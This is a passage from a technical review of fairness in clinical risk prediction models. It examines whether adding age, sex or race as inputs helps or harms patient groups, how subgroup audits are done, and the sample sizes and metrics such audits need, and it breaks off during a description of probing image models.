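Suriyakumar and colleagues then repeated the comparison on six datasets. In five, the groups were combinations of age and sex, and in the sixth, combinations of age and HIV status. The researchers added the attributes as separate terms for age and sex, as a term for each combination, or by training a separate model for each combination. They measured the error rate, the AUC and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bands of predicted risk.

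The next table gives the change in test error, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the five datasets with age and sex. A positive number means that the attributes reduced the error.

| Prediction | Patients | Separate terms: everyone | Separate terms: worst to best group | Separate models: everyone | Separate models: worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −1.0 | −9.6 to 0.0 | +7.0 | −7.8 to +21.7 |
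| Death after cardiogenic shock, several hospitals | 1,341 | −0.4 | −3.1 to 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.6 to +13.0 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, Boston | 5,289 | +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.9 | +2.2 | 0.0 to +7.9 |
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | −6.8 to 0.0 | +2.6 | −8.4 to +10.6 |
| Death in intensive care | 25,366 | −0.2 | −2.5 to +0.8 | +3.2 | −0.6 to +20.8 |

Adding age and sex as separate terms, the usual way of building a clinical score, barely changed overall error, and at least one group did worse in every dataset. The largest losses were in the three smallest datasets. Separate models produced much larger gains and losses. In the sixth dataset, they reduced overall error by 0.4 points but raised it by 23.3 points in one group.

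Misspecification of the kind in the four-group example seems to explain only part of the losses. If it were the main cause, adding a term for each combination of age and sex should have removed the losses. The added terms reduced the worst loss in the intensive-care data from 2.5 points to 0.4, but the worst loss was still 7.8 points in the apnea data and grew to 9.9 in the heart disease data. Random forests, which can represent any combination of age and sex, also left at least one group worse off in four of the five datasets, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. Small samples are a more likely explanation for much of this. The researchers also trained small neural networks, but some of these evidently failed to learn. On the data with HIV status, the blind network had an AUC of about 0.19, far worse than guessing.

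#### The effect of equalising the classes

Before training, Suriyakumar and colleagues equalized the ratio of cases to non-cases across the groups, to avoid what they regard as trivial violations. This limits what we can conclude from their results about age and sex, because differences in base rates are a large part of what these attributes contribute to a clinical model.

In the example of 2,000 people, the true risk among those with a high marker is 30% for men and 15% for women. Suppose a researcher resamples the data so that 15% of each sex has the disease, while cases and non-cases keep their mix of marker levels. The risk with a high marker is then 23% for men and 22% for women. Resampling has removed almost all the predictive information that sex added, although men with a high marker had twice the risk of women with one in the original population.

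This may also be why the AUC hardly changed. Adding age and sex as separate terms changed the overall AUC by at most 0.001 in four of the five datasets and lowered it by 0.007 in the smallest. In the original example, adding sex raised the overall AUC by about 0.05, but only by improving the ranking of men against women, an improvement that depends on unequal base rates. The experiments are therefore good evidence that including an attribute can harm a group, but they probably understate how much age and sex help in ordinary use, where older people die more often than younger people.

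### How many patients the comparison needs

Checking both conditions for six groups takes six comparisons with the blind model and 30 between true and false identities, and each comparison needs enough people. A fifth of the apnea patients went into the test sample, which would include about ten of the 48 women under 30. One extra error would then move their error rate by about ten percentage points.

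A gain in the training data can become a loss in the population. In another constructed example, a group has 60 cases and 65 non-cases in the training data, so an aware model predicts no disease for everyone in the group. On these data, it makes five fewer errors than a blind model that predicts disease for everyone. But in the population, the group has 130 cases for every 120 non-cases, so the aware model makes ten more errors per 250 people.

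Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a group size that is sufficient for a gain in training to carry over to new patients:

n ≥ [4D × log(2n/D + 1) + log(8/δ)] / ε²

Here n is the number of people in the group, ε is the gain in training, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and D measures how flexible the model is. For a linear classifier, D is the number of inputs plus one. The largest gain in the apnea table is 11.3 points, among women under 30. With 26 inputs and a 5% chance of being wrong, the formula requires more than 70,000 women under 30 for a gain of that size, and the study had 48.

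That is a guarantee for the worst conceivable data, and a direct test on new patients needs far fewer people. For error rates, the researchers recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the patients whom the two models classify differently. If the models disagree about one in ten women over 60, and the aware model's true error for them is 2.6 percentage points higher, as in the apnea table, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1,160 such women. Few hospital datasets have that many patients in every combination of age and sex, so failing to detect harm to a small group in a paired comparison is weak evidence that there is none.

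### Leaving age out of models of opioid treatment

Sample size is less of a problem in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (September 2026), which used 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. The researchers trained four types of model to predict whether a patient would stay in treatment for more than 180 days and whether the patient would drop out early. They then retrained each model without race, without ethnicity or without age, but not without sex. In the full models, false-positive rates for women and men differed by less than three points.

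Removing age barely changed the AUC. For the most accurate model, which used boosted trees, the AUC fell from 0.684 to 0.677 for predicting who would stay in treatment and remained at 0.689 for predicting who would drop out. The false-positive rates changed much more among older patients.

| Age | Stayed over 180 days | False positives for staying, with age / without | Dropped out early | False positives for dropping out, with age / without |
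|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 35% | about 8% / 11% | 54% | 31% / 30% |
| 25–54 | 38% | 11% / 12% | 54% | 33% / 32% |
| 55 and over | 50% | 44% / 28% | 58% | 41% / 48% |

(The paper prints the same rate for the two younger groups in the model of staying with age, evidently by mistake. The figure of 8% follows from its ratio of the lowest rate to the highest.)

For staying in treatment, leaving age out roughly halved the gap between the oldest and youngest patients, but for dropping out, it roughly doubled the gap, from 10 points to 18. Both comparisons used the same patients and the same type of model.

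Base rates probably explain much of the difference. Older patients stay in treatment considerably more often than others, so including age raises their predicted chance of staying and puts many of them over the threshold, including many who will leave. They drop out only slightly more often than others. For dropout, other inputs correlated with age probably make their predicted risk too high, and including age lowers it.

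The two errors also have opposite clinical consequences. A patient wrongly predicted to stay (a false positive for staying) might miss out on extra support, while one wrongly predicted to drop out (a false positive for dropping out) gets unneeded reminders or counselling. Leaving age out of the model would prevent the first error for some older patients and cause the second for others.

The paper concludes from the stable AUC that the sensitive attributes were not essential for accuracy and that the models may have used them as shortcuts. The stable AUC does not establish this, because patients aged 55 and over make up only about a tenth of the episodes, and predictions for them can change a great deal without much effect on the overall AUC. Determining whether age was a shortcut or a correction requires knowing which model's probabilities match older patients' outcomes, but the paper does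 not report calibration by age. It also does not report sensitivity for the models without age, so readers cannot see how many correct predictions those models made alongside the false ones.

Random variation in training also affects these comparisons. The researchers trained every model ten times with different random seeds. Across runs, the standard deviation of the false-positive rate in the oldest group was below one percentage point for the boosted trees and five to seven points for the neural network. A difference of several points between one neural network trained with age and one trained without it may therefore be due to chance.

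Al Noman and colleagues included a similar comparison in their October 2026 study of deaths in intensive care. One of their models left out ethnicity, sex and insurance but kept age. They report only that this produced milder trade-offs than some other methods. One of those other methods, which gave different weights to training patients, nearly eliminated false alarms but found only about 15% to 45% of deaths in the typical run, depending on the ethnic group. The remaining methods and the unaltered model found 70% to 96%. The study offers little evidence on whether leaving out the attributes helped women or men.

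### Separate models for women and men

Developers who think that a disease works differently in women and men can train a separate model for each sex, rather than only adding sex as an input. In 2025, Markus compared this approach with a single pooled model in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, using Dutch primary-care records. The pooled model's candidate inputs included age and sex, so the experiment compares two ways of using sex and does not include a model trained without sex as a candidate input.

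One task was to predict dementia within five years among 30,985 people aged 55 to 84.

| AUC for dementia | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, pooled | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Logistic regression, separate | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Boosted trees, pooled | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| Boosted trees, separate | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.828 |

Neither sex gained from having its own model, plausibly because there were too few cases. Only about 360 men and 350 women developed dementia, and a quarter of the patients were held out for testing, so each separate model was trained on about half as many cases as the pooled one. Boosted trees, which need more data than logistic regression, lost more performance. In the other task, predicting hospital readmission, 11% of the 44,938 patients were readmitted, and separate models barely changed the AUC.

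In the last row of the table, which uses separate boosted-tree models for men and women, the overall AUC of 0.808 is lower than the AUC for either sex. This can happen because the overall AUC also counts pairs of a man and a woman, and scores from two separately trained models may not be on quite the same scale. An auditor who looked only within each sex would miss this drop, which matters if a clinic uses one list to decide whom to call in first.

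Markus also compared error rates between the sexes across a range of thresholds. The gaps were wider with separate models, especially for dementia, with no gain in accuracy to offset them. Wider gaps alone do not prove that separate models are less fair, since accurate predictions can produce them. Even the pooled dementia model had higher sensitivity and more false positives in women, although slightly fewer women than men developed the disease. The base rates alone would produce the opposite pattern, so the other inputs must have raised women's scores.

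These results look less favourable to separate models than those of Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose separate models lowered the overall error in four of the five datasets with age and sex. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. For example, Markus left the base rates as they were and split the patients only by sex. In both studies, separate models made the differences between groups larger.

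### Models that miss more disease in women

Some studies report that models miss more disease in women, and the use of sex as an input is one possible cause. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024), Straw, Rees and Nachev rebuilt published models that predict death among 299 patients with heart failure. They trained random forests on four versions of the data: the original, one with equal numbers of women and men, one with only women and one with only men. For each version they tried four sets of inputs: one with sex, one without it, one with only laboratory results and one with only clinical features.

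The models missed a significantly larger share of deaths among women than among men in 13 of the 16 experiments, by 3 to 18 percentage points. In ten of the 16, the model could not have used sex, either because the researchers had removed it or because all the training patients were of the same sex. Even if the other six experiments all showed the gap, at least seven of these ten did too, so leaving sex out did not eliminate it.

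Base rates don't explain the gap either, because 32% of both women and men died. The patients' characteristics explain it better. Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, averaged 31% in men who died and 39% in men who survived, compared with 38% and 42% in women. Men who died were also eight years older on average than men who survived, while the difference among women was less than four years. Ejection fraction and age, two of the most obvious warning signs, therefore predict death less well in women. This looks like what Pfohl and colleagues call presentation shift. A term that raises or lowers every woman's score by the same amount cannot fix it, but better inputs for women might.

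The results need caution because the study was small. Only 34 women died, so a test sample of 30% would contain about ten of them. Straw and colleagues repeated the split and the training 100 times and tested whether the average gap differed from zero, but all 100 runs drew on the same 34 women. The test therefore shows that the gap does not depend on how the researchers split the data, but gives little evidence about whether it would recur in other patients.

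Models of liver disease trained on the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which has records of 441 men and 142 women, show a similar pattern. With sex as an input, the false negative rate was 21 percentage points higher for women than for men in random forests and 24 points higher in logistic regression. In versions with only five inputs, apparently not including sex, the gap was still 18 to 21 points. For both diseases, then, the evidence suggests that the gap comes from the other measurements, the small number of women, or both, rather than from using sex as an input.

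### Race-free and parity-constrained stroke models

Developers can go further than removing an attribute by penalising the model during training whenever its predictions differ between groups, which is called a parity constraint. No study appears to have compared all three designs (with the attribute, without it, and with a parity constraint) for age or sex, but one has done so for race.

In *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction*, Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier finding that common stroke models perform differently for Black and white people. They combined data from three long-running American cohort studies and trained neural networks to predict the time until a stroke. They trained some networks with a parity constraint, some without one, and others without race as an input. They then tested the networks on people held back from training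 and on a fourth cohort.

The constrained models ranked people across groups better but lost calibration within each group. The race-free models fell between the two extremes. Engelhard and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the benefits and harms of the intended use.

The example of 2,000 people shows why calibration conflicts with equal ranking across groups. The aware model is calibrated for both sexes, but it ranks a man with the disease above a healthy woman 88% of the time and a woman with the disease above a healthy man only 42% of the time. The blind model's figures are nearly equal, at 64% and 66%, but its predictions are too high for women and too low for men. Marker levels are the same in both sexes here, so removing sex makes the predictions equal and a parity constraint would change nothing more. In real data, the other inputs differ between groups, and the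 constraint has to suppress their effects too, even where they reflect real differences in risk.

Requiring a model to give all age groups the same distribution of predictions would be hard to defend. A stroke model that did this for 45-year-olds and 80-year-olds would be badly wrong for both. Requiring parity between women and men is less drastic, but it also makes predictions less accurate wherever their risks differ.

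### What a second model adds to an audit

An audit of subgroups compares different people, such as women with men or the old with the young. The paired comparison instead tests two models, one trained with the attribute and one without it, on the same people. Anything that makes death hard to predict at age 85 therefore affects both models. In the Boston audit, the AUC was 0.85 among patients aged 80 and over. If a version trained without age also scored 0.85 among them, the use of age would not explain the low AUC. If it scored 0.88, using age would be making predictions worse for these patients, and the hospital would already have a better model for them.

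The comparison still needs a measure that the attribute can affect. A uniform shift in one sex's scores does not change the AUC within that sex, so comparing this AUC between the models with and without sex could not reveal a wrong term for sex. The same shift would affect calibration, the Brier score and net benefit.

When including the attribute makes predictions worse for a group, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using whichever model predicts best for that group: the one trained without the attribute, the one trained with it, or one trained on that group alone. This is simple, but it still uses the attribute, because the hospital must know a patient's age and sex to pick the model. If the test sample has only ten people in a group, developers will often pick a model that did best by chance, so they need to test it on new patients to find out whether the gain is real.

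A model can meet both conditions and still perform poorly for a group, because the conditions compare it only with the blind model, which may itself be poor for that group. The heart failure models missed more deaths among women whether or not they had sex as an input, so an aware version could match the blind one in every group and still perform worse for women than for men. The conditions also concern averages, so some women may get worse predictions from a model that improves predictions for women on average.

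Wrong labels are harder to correct for, because both models learn from the same records and the auditor scores both against them. If doctors miss half of women's cases in the example, women's Brier scores in the paired comparison stay the same and the model that includes sex still scores better, even though the blind model's predictions are closer to women's true risks. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be a poor guide to a group's interests when developers train on a proxy. An auditor who suspects missed diagnoses would have to repeat the paired comparison on a sample with better labels, such as one from a chart review.

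## Validation of existing risk models by age and sex

A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it without age or sex to compare the two versions. It can still run the model on its own patients and measure performance for each age band and each sex. Researchers have tested well-known risk scores this way in data sets of up to 12 million people, and they usually find that a model ranks older people by risk less accurately than younger people. This could have several causes, only some of which would be defects in the model.

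### Scores for stroke and heart disease

In *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race*, Hong, Pencina and colleagues (2023) tested three published models on 62,482 people from four American studies. Participants were at least 45 years old and had never had a stroke; 54% were women and 29% were Black. Two of the models predict stroke. The third, the pooled cohort equations, predicts heart attacks and strokes together and has separate equations for each sex and for Black and white people.

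The C-index was 0.72 or 0.73 for all three models. It was 0.76 in white women, 0.71 to 0.72 in white men, 0.69 in Black women and 0.64 to 0.66 in Black men. Discrimination was also better under age 60 than at 60 or older, among both Black and white participants. Two new machine learning models did not significantly improve on these results.

The models differed much more in calibration than in how well they ranked people by risk. Over ten years, one stroke model predicted about 5% too few strokes and the other about 16% too many. The pooled cohort equations predicted about 35% too many, as expected, because they also predict heart attacks.

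Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, tested the pooled cohort equations and CHARGE-AF, a score for the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, in two collections of American health records and in UK Biobank, a British volunteer study. Discrimination fell with age in all three data sets. In the largest collection, with 4.75 million people, the C-index of CHARGE-AF fell from 0.721 at ages 45–54 to 0.566 at ages 85–90. For the pooled cohort equations in 1.76 million white women, it fell from 0.655 at ages 40–49 to 0.580 at ages 70–79.

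The study also reports each group's calibration slope, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk are the right size and below 1 when the predictions are too far apart. For CHARGE-AF, the slope fell from 1.222 in the youngest age band to 0.422 in the oldest. Kartoun and colleagues take a low slope as a sign of overestimated risk, but the slope measures the spread of predictions, not their level.

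These slopes are also weak evidence about calibration because they may measure how strongly the score separates people. They are exactly the natural logarithms of two other figures in the paper, the factors by which the rate of atrial fibrillation rises with each standard deviation of the score (3.395 for the youngest band and 1.526 for the oldest). A true calibration slope would match in this way only if the standard deviation were 1.

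CHARGE-AF does not use sex as an input, but its sensitivity and specificity differed widely between women and men. When Kartoun and colleagues counted a five-year risk of 5% or more as high, sensitivity among people aged 65–74 was 31 percentage points lower in women than in men, and specificity was 33 points higher. The score uses height and weight, so it can assign men higher risks without using sex. The pooled cohort equations, which do use sex, had a similar gap in sensitivity. At a ten-year risk threshold of 7.5%, their sensitivity among people aged 50–59 was 38 points lower in women than in men.

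Kartoun and colleagues suggest that the scores may miss women at high risk. Lower sensitivity cannot establish this without the ratio of observed to expected cases in each sex.

An auditor who relied on the C-index, a measure of discrimination, would conclude that heart models serve women better than men, while one who relied on sensitivity would conclude the opposite. CHARGE-AF ranked risk more accurately among women than among men, as did the stroke models. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports good discrimination in Chinese women but only modest discrimination in Chinese men for both the pooled cohort equations and PREVENT, a newer set of American equations. PREVENT was also well calibrated in the women but underestimated risk in the men.

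### Two models from one hospital

In the Boston intensive-care audit by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.955 (95% CI 0.942 to 0.968) at ages 18–49 to 0.853 (95% CI 0.829 to 0.875) at 80 and over. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall, and the model fails separation across age bands.

The bands rank differently on another common measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients die as the threshold changes. It was 0.65 in the youngest band, 0.57 and 0.55 in the middle two, and 0.60 in the oldest. Precision rises with the death rate, so the oldest band's second-highest value partly reflects how many of its patients die.

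A model built on emergency visits to the same hospital performs almost as well in older patients as in younger ones. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) used age, sex and information from the first two hours of the visit to predict whether doctors would admit a patient. They tested the model on 77,481 visits.

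| Group | Visits | Admitted | AUC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 49,124 | 31% | 0.815 | 75% | 32% |
| 65 and over | 28,357 | 56% | 0.809 | 87% | 44% |
| Women | 42,150 | 38% | 0.818 | 80% | 34% |
| Men | 35,331 | 43% | 0.815 | 82% | 36% |

Age probably matters less for ranking patients in this model than in the intensive-care model, where it was the strongest input. Here it is not among the 12 strongest, and the way the patient arrived, the nurse's urgency rating and the number of regular medicines all count for more. The published figures also imply an AUC of about 0.82 for pairs of one younger and one older patient, hardly higher than within either group, so evaluating the age groups separately lowers the AUC only slightly.

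The comparison is limited because two broad age groups could hide a drop in performance among the very old, and because a decision to admit is a different kind of outcome from a death. Although the AUCs were equal, sensitivity and false-positive rates each differed by about 12 percentage points between the age groups at the shared threshold of 35%. Şakiroğlu and Çolak reduced these gaps to between two and three points by using a threshold of 27% for younger patients and 48% for older ones. With these thresholds, the model would flag a younger patient with a 30% predicted chance of admission but not an older patient with a 45% chance.

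### How far age alone can rank people

The early COVID-19 epidemic in England is an unusually clear test because the risk of death rose steeply with age. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (Williamson, Tazare and colleagues, 2022) used OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English general-practice records. Of almost 12 million adults, 7,999 died of COVID-19 within 100 days of 1 March 2020. The death rate was about 1 per 100,000 at ages 18–39 and about 650 per 100,000 at 80 and over.

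The researchers built several models and measured the C-index (which they call the C-statistic) separately by sex and age band. The smallest model used only age and sex. Another added ethnicity, rural or urban residence and the number of other illnesses. The full model had 36 candidate inputs. The table gives the results for the 28-day test period with the most deaths (4,471).

| Inputs | Women 18–69 | Men 18–69 | Women 70–79 | Men 70–79 | Women 80+ | Men 80+ |
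|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.593 | 0.560 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| With number of illnesses, ethnicity and residence | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.775 | 0.730 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Full model | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.835 | 0.796 | 0.776 | 0.763 |

Because each column covers one sex, the smallest model can rank people only by age. Its C-index is about 0.80 among people under 70, an age band that spans half a century, but barely better than chance among people in their seventies. Williamson and colleagues attribute the lower figures in the oldest band to age being less useful for ranking people within it.

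That explanation fits the fall between the first two age bands better than that between the last two. Age alone ranks people slightly better among the over-80s than among those in their seventies, presumably because the oldest band has no upper limit. But the full model's performance falls from 0.835 to 0.776 in women and from 0.796 to 0.763 in men, so the other inputs must be worse at distinguishing those who die from those who survive after 80.

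A model that ranked people well by risk could still be poorly calibrated. One model with a selected set of inputs, which did not account for how common infection was, had a C-index of 0.934 in this period but predicted only a tenth of the deaths that occurred.

### Why discrimination falls with age

Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, provide evidence on several of the possible causes. They tested QRISK3, the score that guidelines in England and Wales recommend for predicting heart disease and stroke, on 494,865 women and 473,392 men from British general practices. They also built a new score, CRISK, with the same inputs. QRISK3 treats people who die of other causes as if they had left the study and still faced the same risk of heart disease. CRISK takes into account that they can no longer develop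 it.

| C-index | Women, QRISK3 | Women, CRISK | Men, QRISK3 | Men, CRISK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.744 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.606 | 0.610 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.590 | 0.594 |

The overall C-index of 0.863 for women is far higher than that of any single age band because age varies less within a band and so helps less to rank people by risk. This explains less well why the C-index differs between bands. It falls from the youngest band to the next, although both span 20 years, and again between the two oldest, which both span ten. A one-year difference in age may distinguish people's risk less in later life, but testing that requires comparing people of the same age.

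A narrower spread of risk would lower the C-index even if every prediction were correct. Suppose half of the people in a younger band have a true risk of 1% and half have 9%, while in an older band the risks are 13% and 21%. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUC of 0.71 in the younger band and 0.57 in the older one. The gap is eight percentage points in both bands, but a ninefold difference in risk separates people better than a 1.6-fold difference. Kartoun and colleagues consider both this explanation and the loss of age as a predictor plausible.

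An auditor can check whether the spread of predictions accounts for an observed AUC by calculating the value that the predictions imply:

implied AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted risks of two different people in the band, and the sums run over all such pairs, each counted in both orders. The term cᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If the observed AUC is clearly lower than the implied one, the predicted differences between people are too large or wrong. If the two match, the model ranks people as well as its predictions allow. But predictions can be close together either because older people's true risks are similar or because the inputs don't distinguish them. Only better inputs can show which explanation is right.

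Older people often die of something else before the predicted event can happen. In *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool*, these competing deaths became more common than new cardiovascular disease among men after the ages of 65–69. QRISK3 overestimated risk in older people, and CRISK, which accounts for competing deaths, was better calibrated. The C-index fell with age almost identically for both scores, so ignoring competing deaths explains part of the calibration error but not the weaker ranking of older patients by risk.

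Competing deaths could still make heart disease harder for any model to predict. *Stroke risk in older British men* tested four scores in men aged 60–79 and found C-indices of only 0.63 to 0.66, which worsened after adjustment for deaths from other causes. Competing deaths cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUC of the intensive-care model, which predicts death from any cause, also falls with age.

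Poorer data is a plausible cause if diagnoses are wrong or missing, but less plausible if measurements are missing. In the English COVID-19 data, more than a million adults had no blood pressure reading. Only 25 of them died of COVID-19, about 2 per 100,000 compared with 67 in the whole population, so most adults without a reading were probably young. In hospital data, the concern is how often staff record measurements. In the Boston intensive-care unit, a linear model that used only the number of times each measurement was recorded reached an AUC of 0.790 at all ages combined. If staff monitor very old patients less closely after agreeing to limit treatment, the same counts would mean something different for them.

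Another possible explanation is that the models themselves are poorer for older people, since most of these scores are fitted to people of all ages at once. Hunter and Kelleher (2022), in *Age Specific Models to Capture the Change in Risk Factor Contribution*, fitted separate models of five-year stroke risk for four age groups and compared them with one model for everyone. The separate models were better calibrated, but better calibration does not necessarily mean better ranking. The researchers had also matched each person who had a stroke with two people of similar age who did not, so the data cannot show how much age itself contributes. CRISK is evidence against this explanation, because Livingstone and colleagues re-estimated its coefficients and let the effects of some inputs vary with age, yet it ranked older people no better than QRISK3 did.

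Performance figures are lower within age bands than overall. The evidence so far suggests this is mainly because age varies little within a band, so it helps less to distinguish patients' risks. The further decline among the oldest patients is more likely to come from their having similar risks, or from inputs that predict little in this group, than from a badly fitted model. More specific analyses could distinguish between these explanations.

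| Explanation | Analysis | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of age as a ranking variable | Compare only people born in the same year | The C-index no longer falls with age |
| Narrower spread of risk | Calculate the implied AUC, then add better inputs | Observed and implied values match, and better inputs change little |
| Competing illness | Predict death from any cause in the same people | The fall becomes smaller |
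| Poorer data | Re-examine a sample of older patients thoroughly | The C-index rises in that sample |
| Poorer model | Train a model on older patients alone and test both models on the same older patients | The new model ranks them better |

A hospital can correct a poorly fitted model and collect better data, and failing to do so could be unfair to older patients. But if older people's risks really are similar to one another, a lower AUC among them is not a sign of unfairness.

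### Ranking patients against other groups

Ranking within a group leaves out every comparison with people outside it, although clinics often treat everyone from one list. A cross-group C-index covers those comparisons, but it needs a separate figure for every ordered pair of groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single figure for each group:

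group-level C-index of group m = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, and i or j belongs to m)

R is the predicted risk and T is the time until the event. The measure is how often the person with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk, across all pairs with at least one member in the group. The group-level AUC replaces the condition on time with the condition that person i had the event and person j did not.

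Wang and colleagues applied both measures to the PREVENT equations, using American health records. Their test sample had 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 had a heart attack, stroke or related event during an average follow-up of seven years. They defined the groups by insurance, ethnicity and race, not by age or sex, but the same issues would arise with any groups.

| Group | C-index within group | Group-level C-index | AUC within group | Group-level AUC |
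|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

For privately insured patients, the C-index was 0.787 within the group and 0.816 at group level. The gap between privately and publicly insured patients grew from 0.104 to 0.186, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a larger disparity that the usual method had hidden. The group-level AUC contradicts this interpretation, because by that measure the model ranks pairs involving publicly insured patients especially well. The two measures also conflict for Asian and Hispanic patients, but in the opposite direction.

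The formulas do not readily explain such large disagreements between the C-index and the AUC. When events are rare, both measures mostly compare a person who had an event with one who did not. The main difference is that the AUC includes pairs in which one person's record ends before the other's event, while the C-index leaves them out. To turn 0.630 into 0.825, these extra pairs would have to make up more than half of the AUC's pairs, even if the model ranked them all correctly. That is hard to reconcile with an average follow-up of seven years.

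The pattern could arise if the two calculations weighted the two kinds of mixed pair differently. Public insurance in the United States covers most people over 65, so publicly insured patients probably have higher predicted risks. The model will usually rank a mixed pair correctly when the publicly insured person has the event, and often wrongly when the other person does. The group's figure would therefore be higher in a calculation that gave more weight to the first kind of pair. Groups with low predicted risks would show the reverse, as the Asian and Hispanic patients do. The paper does not explain the disagreement, and one of the calculations may contain an error.

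Even when calculated correctly, group-level AUC has a serious weakness as a measure of fairness between two groups such as women and men, because every mixed pair counts towards both groups' figures. In the example of 2,000 people, the aware model's group-level AUC is almost equal for men (0.708) and women (0.714), but its cross-group figures, given earlier, are 88% for men with the disease and only 42% for women with it. Wang and colleagues combined the two directions because a single figure is easier to interpret, but this hides which sex the errors affect.

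With age bands, the measure would depend little on how well a model ranks old people among themselves. In the Boston intensive-care data, only about one in eight of the pairs used to calculate a group-level AUC for patients over 80 would consist of two such patients. An auditor who cares about a shared list would learn more from seeing the two cross-group directions reported separately. The auditor would still need to check unequal figures against calibration, because the aware model in the example estimates everyone's risk correctly.

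### What a clean audit of a small group can exclude

*KAISEN* shows how large a gap can go undetected when a group is small. It used 12,000 simulated patients for each of 16 diseases and measured the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or false-positive rate. The gap averaged 11.3 percentage points across age groups and 3.4 points between the sexes, and neither was statistically significant for any disease.

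The smallest gap that such a test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of cases in the smallest group and p is the assumed rate, here 30%. The smallest age group had about 30 cases, which gives a detectable gap of 33 points. With 149 cases in the smaller sex group, it is 15 points. By this formula, the audit would have missed a true 20-point gap between age groups more often than not. The formula is somewhat pessimistic when the other group is larger, because it treats both as equally small.

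The observed 11.3-point gap is not good evidence of a real difference either. Four age groups form six pairs, and the largest of six noisy differences will be above zero even if the model treats every group identically.

By the same formula, the smallest detectable gap in sensitivity for the youngest band in the Boston intensive-care audit is about 17 points, based on about 114 deaths among 1,968 patients. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,320 deaths in each group. At that unit's death rates, this would require roughly 7,700 patients aged 80 and over, or 22,700 under 50.

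A perfect score in a small group also leaves the model's true performance there uncertain. If a model flags all 20 patients who died in a group, its true sensitivity in that group could still be as low as 86%, based on a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit.

Confidence intervals show which levels of performance an audit can rule out. Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged groups with an AUC below 0.867. Women passed fairly securely, with an interval from 0.875 to 0.904. Patients aged 80 and over were flagged, but their interval runs from 0.829 to 0.875, so their true AUC could lie on either side of the limit. No age or sex group was very small, but the audit included only 348 Hispanic patients, of whom about 28 died. This group passed with an AUC of 0.878 and an interval from 0.808 to 0.937, which rules out a collapse in performance but not an AUC well below that of the oldest patients.

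## Images and heart tracings that reveal age and sex

A neural network that interprets chest X-rays or electrocardiograms (ECGs) usually receives only the image or the tracing. It counts as attribute-blind if age and sex are not inputs, but the data still contain information about both. *Electrocardiographic sex index* describes a network that distinguishes women's ECGs from men's with an AUC of 0.947 in its developers' own hospital data and 0.916 in outside data. Sex is harder to identify from younger children's ECGs. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, the AUC for sex ranged from 0.61 in younger children to 0.96 in teenagers and young adults. One of the networks in *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* estimates age from an ECG with an average error of 6.9 years.

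### Probing a disease model for age and sex

These networks had age or sex as their target. To find out whether a disease model has picked up the same information, researchers use a probe:

1. Train the disease model. It converts each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called its representation, and calculates the disease score from them.
2. Freeze the part that produces the representation.
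3. Train a second, simple model to predict age or sex from those numbers.
4. Test the second model on new patients.

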